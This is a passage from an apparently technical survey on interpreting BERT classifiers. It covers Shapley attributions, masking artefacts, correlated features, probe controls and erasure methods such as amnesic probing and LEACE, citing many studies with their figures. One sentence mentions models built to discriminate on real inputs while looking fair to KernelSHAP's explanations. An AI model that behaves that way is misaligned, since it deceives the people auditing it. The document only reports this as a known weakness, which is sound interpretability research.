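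Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, choose both the phrases and their replacements by hand. They compare a sentence about a company that reported "strong earnings for this quarter" with a neutral version about a "financial statement for this year". FinBERT's sentiment score, the probability of positive minus that of negative, is 0.94 for the first and −0.04 for the second. The Shapley values are 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for "for this quarter". With "stable" instead of "strong", the adjective gets 0.57 and "earnings" rises to 0.34. The noun's value depends heavily on the adjective beside it, and averaging over all occurrences of "earnings", or over all nouns, would hide this dependence.

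Chen and Guo prove that if replacing a phrase with a stronger one never lowers the score, whatever the other phrases are, the new phrase's Shapley value is at least as high as the old one's, because each marginal contribution is at least as large. They also show that one can compare the same phrase between two models or classes under similar conditions, but generally cannot compare different phrases in different models. By the same reasoning, one should not conclude from raw values that names matter more for sport than numerals do for the economy.

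Chen and Guo extend the method to the risk sections of companies' annual reports, treating the text under each heading as one player. ChatGPT 5.2 rated the 2022 report of Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, at 10 out of 10 for risk. The method attributed 4.04 of those points to credit risks and 2.75 to market and liquidity risks. Chen and Guo take this as a sign that the method captures the causes of the collapse, but these were mainly interest rates and a lack of liquidity, not credit. ChatGPT's training data may also well have included information about the collapse. ChatGPT gave Wells Fargo's 2024 report a 10 too.

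Other researchers build syntax into the method. *SCAR* (2025) divides a reward among the parts of a generated text, using noun phrases and verb phrases as players. *SyntaxShap* (2024) considers only coalitions that fit the sentence's dependency tree. Values from such methods are poor evidence that a model follows syntax, because the methods themselves use syntax to calculate them.

A researcher could treat each grammatical category as one player and remove all its words together. The value of "all names" in a text would then come directly from the classifier's outputs, which generally gives a different result from adding up separate word values. Beyer and Frassinelli's 11 word classes would form 2,048 coalitions per chunk, few enough to compute the Shapley values exactly. At 0.02 seconds per coalition, scoring all 6,674 chunks would take about three days. Frequent classes would still tend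 to have higher values, and a text without nouns is very unlike the articles the classifier was trained on.

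## How masking and correlated features distort the values

A news article without its nouns is an extreme case, but all input attribution relies heavily on damaged text. The Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight, so on average half of the words are missing. Mask tokens fill only about 12% of positions in BERT's original training, and fine-tuning normally uses none. In a 20-token sentence, only 10% of the weight in a token's Shapley value comes from comparisons where both inputs have at most two masks.

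### Reactions to damaged text

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives the example of a BERT classifier that learns sentiment from single dictionary words. Masking the word leaves only a mask token, which never occurred in the labelled data, so the classifier's output depends on chance factors such as the random starting weights.

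Suppose one such classifier gives "excellent" a 0.95 probability of being positive and gives the mask token 0.50. The Shapley value of "excellent" is then 0.45. A classifier trained from another random start could give the word the same 0.95 but give the mask token 0.90. The value would then be only 0.05, even though both classifiers learned the same thing about "excellent".

A more common objection to masking is that nobody can tell whether a drop in the score comes from lost information or from the strangeness of the input. Hase and colleagues reply that for a given trained classifier there is nothing to tell apart, because replacing the words caused the drop. They object instead that masking can make attributions depend on the classifier's random seed, whereas people expect them to reflect what it learned from data. Researchers can test this by training several classifiers from different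 seeds and comparing their outputs on complete and on heavily masked sentences. If the classifiers agree on the complete sentences but not on the masked ones, the Shapley values partly reflect the seed. This may be one reason why the two film-review classifiers of Zafar and colleagues, which differed only in their initial weights, never had the same top quarter of tokens.

In the simplest case, masking changes the classifier's output by an amount that depends only on how many words are masked. By additivity and symmetry, each word receives an equal share of the total change. If masking all 20 words lowers the probability by 0.40 through this effect alone, each word's value rises by 0.02. The ranking does not change, but words that the classifier ignores now have positive values. A researcher who adds up values by part of speech would attribute 0.20 to ten function words even if the classifier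 ignores them all.

Masking some words probably damages a sentence more than masking others. Masking "whistle" in "blew the whistle" leaves a stranger sentence than masking an adverb at the end does, and if the classifier reacts to that strangeness, the ranking changes as well as the values.

### Which replacement does least harm

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing tokens. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, each with ten random seeds, on SNLI (inference between sentences) and SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews). They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens, the same ones for every method, and measured how much accuracy fell.

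The two best methods were the mask token and an attention mask, which stops the other tokens from drawing on the removed one. The largest lead of the better of these over the third-best method ranged from 1.6 to 5.5 percentage points, depending on the model and task. Deleting the tokens was up to 4.7 points worse than the attention mask for RoBERTa on film reviews. Replacing their vectors with zeros was up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token for BERT on the same task.

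Sampled replacements, which a language model chose to fit the remaining words, were regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. Hase and colleagues treat accuracy as a measure of how familiar the inputs are to the classifier, but this is doubtful for sampled words, because low accuracy does not show that the text is unnatural. If the language model fills the gap in "a … film" with "dull", the result is natural English, but the classifier may still get the original label wrong because the new word is misleading.

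A more thorough remedy is to train the classifier on masked text as well as complete text. Hase and colleagues added a copy of every text to each training batch, keeping only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, and gave the copy the original label. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points across six data sets. Accuracy on incomplete texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between the removal methods almost disappeared.

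The training also made the best explanations look worse. On SNLI, Hase and colleagues searched at random for small sets of words that would keep the classifier confident in its original prediction. Compared with the complete text, the best sets for the ordinary classifier raised its confidence by 1.5 points, while the best sets for the classifier trained on masked copies lowered its confidence by 15.4 points. Hase and colleagues infer that unfamiliar inputs make it easy to find words that push confidence to an extreme, so part of the apparent sufficiency was an artefact.

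This remedy produces a new classifier, so it suits researchers who are about to train one, but not those who must explain one already in use. It takes little compute when BERT is frozen, because only the small classifier needs training, using the vectors of masked sentences. In their morphology study, Ács and colleagues went further and trained a separate probe for every pattern of masks.

### Words that always occur together

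Even a classifier that handles gaps well leaves open what a missing word should stand for. Let $f$ be the classifier, $x_S$ the visible words and $X_{\bar S}$ random words for the remaining positions. The conditional version of the worth, which is Lundberg and Lee's original definition, draws the missing words to fit the visible ones:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

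The interventional version draws them without regard to the visible ones:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) illustrates the difference with a model that reads only one of two related features. A version for text might use "Hong" and "Kong". Suppose that half of all texts contain both words and the other half contain neither. A classifier outputs 1 if it finds "Hong" and 0 otherwise, and it never looks at "Kong". For a text with both words, the worths are:

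| Visible words | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Hong" | 1 | 1 |
| "Kong" | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of "Hong"** | **0.25** | **0.50** |
| **Shapley value of "Kong"** | **0.25** | **0** |

In the conditional version, seeing "Kong" is enough to know that "Hong" is there too, so both words get the same credit. In the interventional version, "Kong" gets no credit because changing it never changes the output. The two values for "Kong" get closer as the words become less dependent. If "Kong" matched "Hong" in only 90% of texts, its conditional value would be 0.20, and at 50% it would be zero.

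*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) points out that KernelSHAP in effect computes interventional Shapley values, because it treats features as independent.

Masking words in BERT partly resembles both the interventional and the conditional version. It looks interventional because it involves no sampling. But BERT was originally trained to predict masked words from their context, so the vector at the masked position in "[MASK] Kong" may contain much of the information that "Hong" would have supplied. The classifier could then behave as if "Hong" were visible, and "Kong" would receive credit as in the conditional version.

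Training the classifier on masked copies of the texts moves the values further toward the conditional version. The best prediction for a masked text with its original label is the probability of the label given the visible words, which is what the conditional version describes. The classifier should therefore learn to respond to "Kong" when "Hong" is missing. The credit for "Kong" is then accurate, but it describes a classifier that reads both words.

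### True to the model or true to the data

Kumar and colleagues see a dilemma in choosing whether to use conditional values. These values can credit features the model never uses, and computing them requires a second model of how all the features are related. They also change when a duplicate feature is counted as a separate player.

Interventional values avoid these problems, but they require running the model on combinations that never occur, such as a text with "Kong" but no "Hong". How the model behaves on such inputs may be irrelevant to real texts. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the artificial ones that KernelSHAP creates, so that the explanations make the models look fair.

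Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reply in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between the two versions depends on the goal. They recommend interventional values for learning how a particular model works, and conditional values, which they call observational, for learning about the world that produced the data.

They support this with two experiments. In the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set the top features to their averages one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. However, this result was certain in advance because the model is linear. In a linear model, the interventional value of a feature is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, its coefficient times its distance from the average, and setting the feature to its average lowers the log-odds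 by exactly that amount.

In the second, more informative experiment, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, chose 40 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as their sum plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values did, because they gave some credit to genes the lasso had dropped. Interventional values did about as well when the regression spread its weights over correlated genes, and this approach took seconds instead of six hours.

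Conditional Shapley values for the preposition "on" after an expression could support the claim that the preposition indicates in English whether the expression is an idiom, but not that the classifier uses it. Most studies that ask what a BERT classifier relies on therefore need interventional values, despite their unnatural inputs.

Not everyone accepts this division. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Janzing and colleagues recommend interventional values for almost all purposes, while Aas and colleagues prefer conditional values in risk management because interventional ones can be implausibly large for highly correlated features. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes a decomposition that unifies the two kinds of values.

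Another compromise is to compute interventional values using only realistic combinations of features. This would not help with "Hong Kong", because if the two words always occur together, no realistic text can show which of them the classifier relies on.

### Which of two equivalent words gets the credit

Nothing in the training data favours "Hong" over "Kong", so training with another random seed could produce a classifier that relies on "Kong" instead. The interventional values would then be 0 for "Hong" and 0.50 for "Kong", rather than 0.50 and 0. Each set of values is correct for its own classifier, but neither supports a general claim about what BERT classifiers learn from such texts.

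Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of correlated features can be at once faithful to the model, stable under retraining, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair. Their proof is that if two equally good models order a pair in opposite ways, one ranking cannot agree with both. Conditional values do not solve this when the two features have equal effects, because at best they rank the two features as tied.

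Caraker and colleagues found that retraining the model changed some rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets. They recommend averaging the values over at least 25 models, which reduced such reversals to under 1% in their tests. The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce rather than what any one classifier does, which is often more appropriate for a linguistic claim about BERT in general. Training 25 small classifiers on frozen vectors, as in the idiom study, would take less than an hour, but fine-tuning BERT 25 times takes much more compute.

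### "Not" and "good"

Correlation is a relation between words in the data, whereas an interaction happens inside the classifier. Suppose a sentiment classifier works in log-odds, with 0 for an empty text, 2 for "good", −0.5 for "not" and −2 for "not good". The Shapley values are

$$\phi_{\text{good}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(2 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-2 + 0.5) = 0.25, \qquad \phi_{\text{not}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(-0.5 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-2 - 2) = -2.25$$

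"Good" appears almost neutral. In fact it raises the score by 2 without "not" and lowers it by 1.5 with it.

Kumar and colleagues give a more general example, in which a model multiplies independent features that each average zero. If any feature is missing, the expected output is zero, so only the complete set has a nonzero value and all features get equal shares of it. With two features of 0.1 and 10, the output is 1 and each gets 0.5. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values make intuitive sense for models that add up their features but are hard to interpret for others.

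One reply is to measure the interactions as well. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Hierarchical Linguistic Interactions in DNNs*, compare the value of a phrase as a single player with the values its words have when the other words of the phrase are absent. Their example is "green hand", meaning a novice, where the two words contribute to the meaning jointly. For two words $i$ and $j$, the result is the same as the Shapley interaction index:

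$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)\bigr]$$

The interaction score for "not good" is −2 + 0.5 − 2 + 0 = −3.5, which shows that "not" reverses the effect of "good". Zhang and colleagues use such scores to build a tree for each sentence, merging neighbouring words or phrases that interact strongly. Only neighbours can merge, so the tree is less suited to expressions split by other words, such as "look up" in "look the number up".

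### Testing interaction methods on known rules

Interaction scores for BERT are hard to check because nobody knows the correct answer. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, therefore began with artificial languages. They trained small recurrent networks to distinguish correct strings from strings with one altered symbol, and continued until the networks made no errors on the training or test data.

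In the first language, a string is correct if its first two symbols are identical. A good method should give this pair the strongest interaction. Jumelet and Zuidema measured this with a relative rank, which is 1 if the pair always ranks first and about 0.5 if the scores are random. The Shapley interaction index scored 0.70 when they replaced missing symbols with zero vectors and 1.00 when they drew replacements from other strings, correct or incorrect.

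The second language consists of correctly nested brackets of two types, as in "([])[]", where each bracket should interact most with its partner. Jumelet and Zuidema then applied the methods to a RoBERTa model fine-tuned to judge whether English sentences are acceptable, and checked whether each word interacts most with its governing word in the dependency tree. The table compares the Shapley interaction index with group ablation, which removes both symbols and records the change in output.

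| Replacement for missing symbols | Brackets, group ablation | Brackets, Shapley interaction | English, group ablation | English, Shapley interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | 0.684 | 0.555 | 0.702 | 0.746 |
| Padding token | | | 0.757 | 0.668 |
| Same bracket of the other type | 1.000 | 1.000 | | |
| Random, each symbol separately | 0.822 | 0.876 | 0.518 | 0.714 |
| Random, all symbols jointly | 0.938 | 0.923 | 0.491 | 0.696 |
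| Random, fitted to visible symbols | 0.956 | 0.989 | | |

On brackets, the choice of replacement mattered far more than the choice between these two methods. With the same network and index, one replacement gave a perfect score and another gave a nearly random one. Of the methods that need no special knowledge of the language, the conditional one in the last row came closest to the known rule.

A network could reach 100% on the brackets by counting them, without checking the nesting, because changing one bracket always makes the number of opening and closing brackets of some type unequal. So Jumelet and Zuidema's argument that a network without errors must have learned the rules doesn't hold for the brackets. But the perfect scores for finding a bracket's partner make it unlikely that the network only counted. If it did, it would treat all closing brackets of a type alike, and no method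 could consistently pick out the right one. The errors with other replacements therefore come from the replacements.

The results for English are different. Zero vectors, which did worst on brackets, gave one of the highest scores for RoBERTa, and random words did worse. A method that works on an artificial language may therefore not work on a real one. What counts as a good score is also unclear, because RoBERTa may not use dependencies in the way the test assumes. As with Beyer and Frassinelli's word pairs, the comparison needs a baseline that accounts for distance, since a method that gave high scores to neighbouring words would also beat 0.5.

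Jumelet and Zuidema tested only sentences of up to 14 tokens so that they could calculate the index exactly. For longer texts, a practical minimum is to repeat the analysis with two or three replacements and report only the interactions that appear with all of them.

### Can attributions reveal how a model behaves?

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) make a more fundamental objection in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They consider someone who sees a feature's attribution and wants to decide between two descriptions of the model near that input, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. They prove that for SHAP and similar methods, no decision rule is guaranteed to beat random guessing. In terms of error rates,

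$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \leq 1$$

which is what a coin toss achieves. The theorem covers every method that is complete (another name for efficiency) and linear (if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function).

The proof constructs a model with any desired behaviour near the input and any desired attribution. This is possible because the attribution also depends on the model's outputs for the distant inputs used to compute the average. For example, suppose the preposition in a sentence is the only player, and a classifier gives the sentence a probability of 0.6 of being idiomatic with "on", 0.2 with "at" and 1.0 with "about". If the three prepositions are equally likely replacements, the average is 0.6 and the value of "on" is zero, even though replacing "on" with either of the others changes the output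 by 0.4.

The theorem mainly requires that the features be continuous and that the set of possible models contain certain piecewise linear functions, as it does for neural networks of reasonable size. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof can be extended to discrete features with more than a few values. The result describes the worst case over all these models, so attributions may still work well for the classifiers that people actually train.

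Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested trained networks, on five tabular and three image data sets. They used SHAP to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to small changes in that feature. SHAP's predictions were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Simpler methods such as gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images. Bilodeau and colleagues did not test text, where a word cannot be raised by 10%, so their results do not carry over directly to questions about masked or replaced words.

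*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it narrows down what the model might predict for other inputs, beyond what the prediction itself reveals. SHAP values are not informative if the user knows only that the model is a decision tree, but they become informative if the user also knows that the tree is shallow. The proofs concern tabular data, but the principle suggests that someone who explains a BERT classifier should provide separate evidence that it behaves simply on the sentences in question.

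A researcher can use the scores computed for KernelSHAP to check how well the values summarise the classifier's behaviour. This involves setting some coalitions aside, estimating the values from the rest, and seeing how well sums of values predict the scores of those set aside. In the example of "not good", the sums would predict 0.25 for "good" alone and −2.25 for "not" alone, but the true scores are 2 and −0.5. Errors this large suggest that the values are a poor summary.

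Using phrases as players may help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, where attributions to groups can succeed. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of defining the question precisely and querying the model. For example, one can test whether a classifier responds to the preposition by trying a hundred prepositions, which takes about two seconds.

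### Credit for irrelevant features

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses a strict definition of relevance from logic. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever the values of the other features. The paper shows that irrelevant features can have nonzero Shapley values and that relevant features can have Shapley values of zero.

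Their smallest example has three yes-or-no features, which could stand for words. If a sentence contains "referee", the classifier calls it idiomatic only if it also contains "on". Otherwise, the classifier calls it idiomatic only if it contains "employer". Take a sentence with "referee" and "employer" but no "on", such as "The referee blew the whistle and waved to her employer". The presence of "referee" and the absence of "on" guarantee an output of 0, for literal, so "employer" is irrelevant.

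The worth of a coalition is the average output over all combinations of values for the unknown features, with each combination treated as equally likely. It is 0.5 when no features are known.

| Feature | Shapley value | In a minimal guarantee? |
|---|---|---|
| "referee" present | −0.250 | Yes |
| "on" absent | −0.375 | Yes |
| "employer" present | 0.125 | No |

"Employer" gets credit because it makes an idiomatic reading more likely when it is unknown whether "referee" is present. By contrast, in "The referee blew the whistle on her employer", "referee" has a value of 0 even though it belongs to a minimal guarantee together with "on", because its contributions of 0.25 and −0.25 cancel out.

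Relevance and Shapley values arguably measure different things, but *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) argues that the gap between them can be extreme, with essential features getting zero and irrelevant ones ranking highest. It also argues that this contradicts the usual interpretation of Shapley values, in which a feature without influence gets zero.

An "irrelevant" word can still influence the output. Removing "referee" from the first sentence changes the output to idiomatic, but only because "employer" is there. "Employer" therefore affects how easily the prediction could change, even though it is not needed to guarantee the prediction. The null player axiom does not apply to "employer", because the word changes the worth of some coalitions, so the example refutes a common reading of Shapley values rather than the axiom itself.

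The assumption that all combinations are equally likely is also far from true of language, since it implies that half of all sentences contain "referee". More realistic frequencies would change the numbers, but not the basic difference between the two concepts. The later *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs similar cases with continuous features and outputs, so the problem is not limited to yes-or-no features.

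One response is to keep the Shapley value but change how each coalition's worth is defined, as *The Explanation Game* (2025) does. For instance, a coalition could be worth 1 if its features guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the first sentence, "referee" and the absence of "on" would then get 0.5 each and "employer" would get 0, as the logical definition requires.

Scoring a set of words by whether it guarantees the prediction is unlikely to work for BERT. The guarantee has to hold for every possible word in every masked position, and some choice of words will nearly always change the prediction. If only the complete sentence guarantees the prediction, each word in a 20-word sentence gets a Shapley value of 0.05, whatever the classifier has learned.

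## Testing whether the model uses the information

Studies of BERT classifiers often conclude that the model "relies on syntax" or "captures topic". Such a phrase can mean any of four claims, and each needs different evidence. The example property in the table is the passive voice, as in "the whistle was blown".

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | BERT's vectors differ between active and passive sentences | A probe that clearly beats its controls |
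| Useful for training | Passive sentences in the training data improve the idiom classifier | Retraining with and without them, with topics and expressions held constant |
| Influential | Words that mark the passive, such as "was", change a prediction | Removing or replacing those words in the input |
| Used | The classifier computes its answer with an internal representation of voice | Changing that representation and observing the predictions |

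Shapley values for training data measure how much the examples help training, and those for input words measure how much the words affect a prediction. Either can be high for a linguistic property that the classifier doesn't represent. For example, a classifier might not represent the passive voice, but passive sentences might still help training only because many of them come from news reports about companies, and "was" might change a prediction because it marks the past tense.

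Being able to read information from BERT's vectors doesn't show that the model uses it, either. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher cite several studies that recovered syntactic trees from BERT's vectors, but also one by Glavaš and Vulić in which extra training on parsing did not improve BERT's performance.

### Controls for probes

To interpret a probe's accuracy, we need to know how well the same probe does when some of the information is missing. A new random vector for each sentence contains no information about the text, so a probe that beats chance on such vectors points to a flaw in the experiment. An untrained BERT, which has the usual architecture but random weights, still gives each token its own vector, so a probe can recognise tokens. Simpler embeddings such as fastText, which builds word vectors from character sequences, contain what pretraining can learn about single words but nothing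 about the sentence around them.

*Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* reports several of these controls. The table shows the average accuracy over its 247 tasks.

| Source of the vectors | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always the most common label) | 41.0% |
| Multilingual BERT with random weights throughout | 67.0% |
| Multilingual BERT with pretrained token vectors but random layers | 73.5% |
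| fastText | 83.3% |
| Pretrained multilingual BERT | 90.4% |

The fully random model beats always guessing the most common label by just over half as much as the pretrained model does. The target words in the test data do not appear in the probe's training data, but some of their parts do. Multilingual BERT splits a target word into 3.1 tokens on average, and the last one, which the probe usually reads, is often an ending such as "-ed". The probe can recognise that ending even if its vector is arbitrary. Masking nearby words or shuffling the sentence hardly affects the random models, which fits this explanation.

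Comparing BERT with a random model indicates how much accuracy word identity alone can provide. Ács and colleagues decline to use random models as baselines because probes on them mostly pick up word identity, but this is what makes the comparison informative. fastText is the stricter control, and its gap to BERT varies greatly between tasks. For the grammatical number of verbs, BERT reaches 95.8% and fastText 95.2%, so context hardly helps the probe. For the grammatical case of adjectives, the figures are 87.6% and 70.3%.

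Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, assigned each distinct word a random part-of-speech tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "whistle" might always be tagged as a preposition. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising the tag for each word. The probe's input vectors came from ELMo, a language model that preceded BERT.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
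|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the largest one can memorise nearly any set of tags. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but it is more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because words are easier to identify from it.

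Random tags are still a standard control, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents them as the baseline for probes. However, they do not isolate the probe's own ability as cleanly as Hewitt and Liang intended. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that was 74.5% accurate on random tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones, although other tests suggested that the probe learned little by itself. The paper explains that the vectors encode word identity, which is all the random tags depend on. A high score on random tags can therefore be due to the vectors as well as the probe.

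The control also has to suit the task. The morphology study tests probes only on new target words, whose random tags a probe could not have learned, so selectivity would be high for any probe. In the idiom data, the same expression occurs with both labels, and the closest equivalent to the control is to test the classifier on expressions it has never seen.

### Erasing a property from the vectors

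To test whether BERT uses a property, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed it from BERT's final vectors and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. A linear probe reads a property along some direction in the vector space. If $\hat w$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the method changes each vector $h$ to

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat w)\,\hat w$$

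One such projection is rarely enough to remove a property. Suppose a vector stores a property $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe reads the first number. The projection leaves $(0, y)$, so a new probe can read the second number. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives this example and tests the problem on small sequence models. After Jiang removed the probe's direction, a newly trained probe recovered the original accuracy in every case. Therefore, neither a drop in the model's performance after a single projection nor the lack of one shows whether the model needs the property.

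Elazar and colleagues avoid this problem by training a new probe after each projection and projecting again, until a linear probe is at most one point better than always choosing the most common label. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions. The table gives their results for BERT with the original word visible in the input. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly.

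| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
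| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Erasing coarse part-of-speech information lowers BERT's accuracy by 32 points, while removing as many random directions lowers it by only about four. The words that BERT predicts afterwards suggest how it had used the information. In a version of the experiment that masked the original words, accuracy on determiners fell from 82% to 17%, but accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and" in one sentence, and "say" instead of "of" in another.

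Testing only the last layer can miss information that BERT has already used. For example, phrase boundaries are readable, but erasing them from the final vectors does no harm. When Elazar and colleagues erased them from earlier layers instead, with the words masked, the loss was greatest in layers 5 to 7.

How well a probe reads a property also has almost no correlation with how much erasing that property hurts performance (0.085). With only six properties, however, the correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant. Phrase boundaries are better evidence that a readable property can be unimportant for a given step.

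### What else the erasure removes

Removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors leaves very little information of any kind. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated part of the experiment with two methods that remove fewer directions. For each class, mean projection removes the direction from the average of that class to the average of all the others. LEACE also uses the labels to find a small subspace to remove, and is proven to leave no linear information about the property. Both methods needed to remove only 41, 45 and 12 directions for the three properties in the table, which shows word prediction accuracy after each kind of removal.

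| Property | Repeated projection | Random, same number | Mean projection | Random, same number | LEACE | Random, same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 94.0 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Part of speech, fine | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 93.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

With repeated projection, removing random directions hurt performance more than removing the actual property in two of three cases. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that this method can't establish a causal link for those two properties. For dependency labels, random removal was almost bound to hurt more, because their replication used 779 projections. Removing 779 random directions erases all 768 dimensions of the vector, so BERT presumably predicts the same word every time.

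The newer methods still show that parts of speech matter, but the effect is much smaller. Erasing coarse parts of speech lowers performance by 21 points with repeated projection and by four with LEACE, although a linear probe can't recover them after either method. Most of the loss with repeated projection therefore probably came from damage to other information.

A more precise method does not solve the problem of correlated properties. In "The boy with the keys locks the door", the verb agrees with "boy", but "keys" is closer to it. If subjects and nearby nouns often have the same number in the training sentences, a probe for the nearby noun's number will partly detect the subject's number. Erasing the information the probe uses could then disrupt verb agreement even if BERT ignores "keys". Elazar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. As a check, they gave BERT the correct labels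 back and retrained its output layer, which restored performance for most properties. They note that this doesn't rule out the loss of a correlated property, because the retrained layer could use the returned labels to make up for it.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measure this side effect on such sentences in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*. They train separate probes for the number of the subject and the number of the nearby noun, on data in which the two are independent. When they intervene on the subject's number, completeness measures how fully the subject probe's output changes as intended, and selectivity measures how little the other probe's output changes. (Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" differently.) Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.6 give a reliability of 0.72.

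No method was reliable in every layer of BERT, and more complete interventions tended to be less selective. Changing the subject from singular to plural in the vectors was more reliable than erasing its number. It also allows the more specific prediction that BERT should then prefer "lock" to "locks", whereas after an erasure any kind of damage can lower accuracy. The more reliable interventions also had larger effects on BERT's choice of verb, as we would expect if BERT uses the subject's number.

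Jiang reaches a similar conclusion for other models by removing whole subspaces instead of single directions. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their relative accuracy, while removing random subspaces of the same size caused a loss of less than 3%. However, the erased property in these tasks was the answer itself, such as whether a string contains an odd number of ones, so a large loss is less surprising than it would be after erasing parts of speech from a sentiment classifier. The results also cover only information that a linear probe can find.

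### Changing one property in the text

Researchers can often make the same kind of change in the input, without access to the vectors. They might give BERT "The boy with the keys", "The boys with the keys" and "The boy with the key", and compare the probabilities it assigns to "locks" and "lock" after each. If the more probable verb changes with the subject and not with the nearby noun, BERT is doing more than copying the number of the closest noun.

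For idioms, a good starting point is a sentence Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher quote about a football complex in Middlesbrough, which begins "The whistle has finally been blown on a controversial battle". The use is idiomatic, but the sporting topic or the passive verb could lead a classifier to label it literal. If that happens, replacing the football complex with a car park tests the role of topic, and making the sentence active tests the role of voice. Replacing Middlesbrough with Sunderland provides a baseline, because that edit should not matter.

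Each edit also changes particular words, so a conclusion about voice requires many sentences with different verbs and subjects. Some properties are hard to isolate this way. The grammatical "Whose hat should Tonya wear?" differs from the ungrammatical "Whose should Tonya wear hat?" only in word order, so replacing a single word cannot turn one into the other. Edited sentences show that the output depends on a property, but they don't show where in the network BERT represents it.

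### Attention heads as players

Shapley values can help locate where a network uses linguistic information if the players are components of the network. In *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, Fekete and Bjerva ask whether BERT and RoBERTa have separate subnetworks for different grammatical phenomena. The players are the 144 attention heads in each model, and a gate removes a head from a coalition by setting its output to zero.

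The sentences come from BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and the ungrammatical "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". It covers 67 constructions with 1,000 pairs each. Fekete and Bjerva trained a classifier to pick the grammatical sentence from two with the same construction. They reshuffled the pairs, so the two sentences usually differ in many words and the classifier cannot just look for a single changed word.

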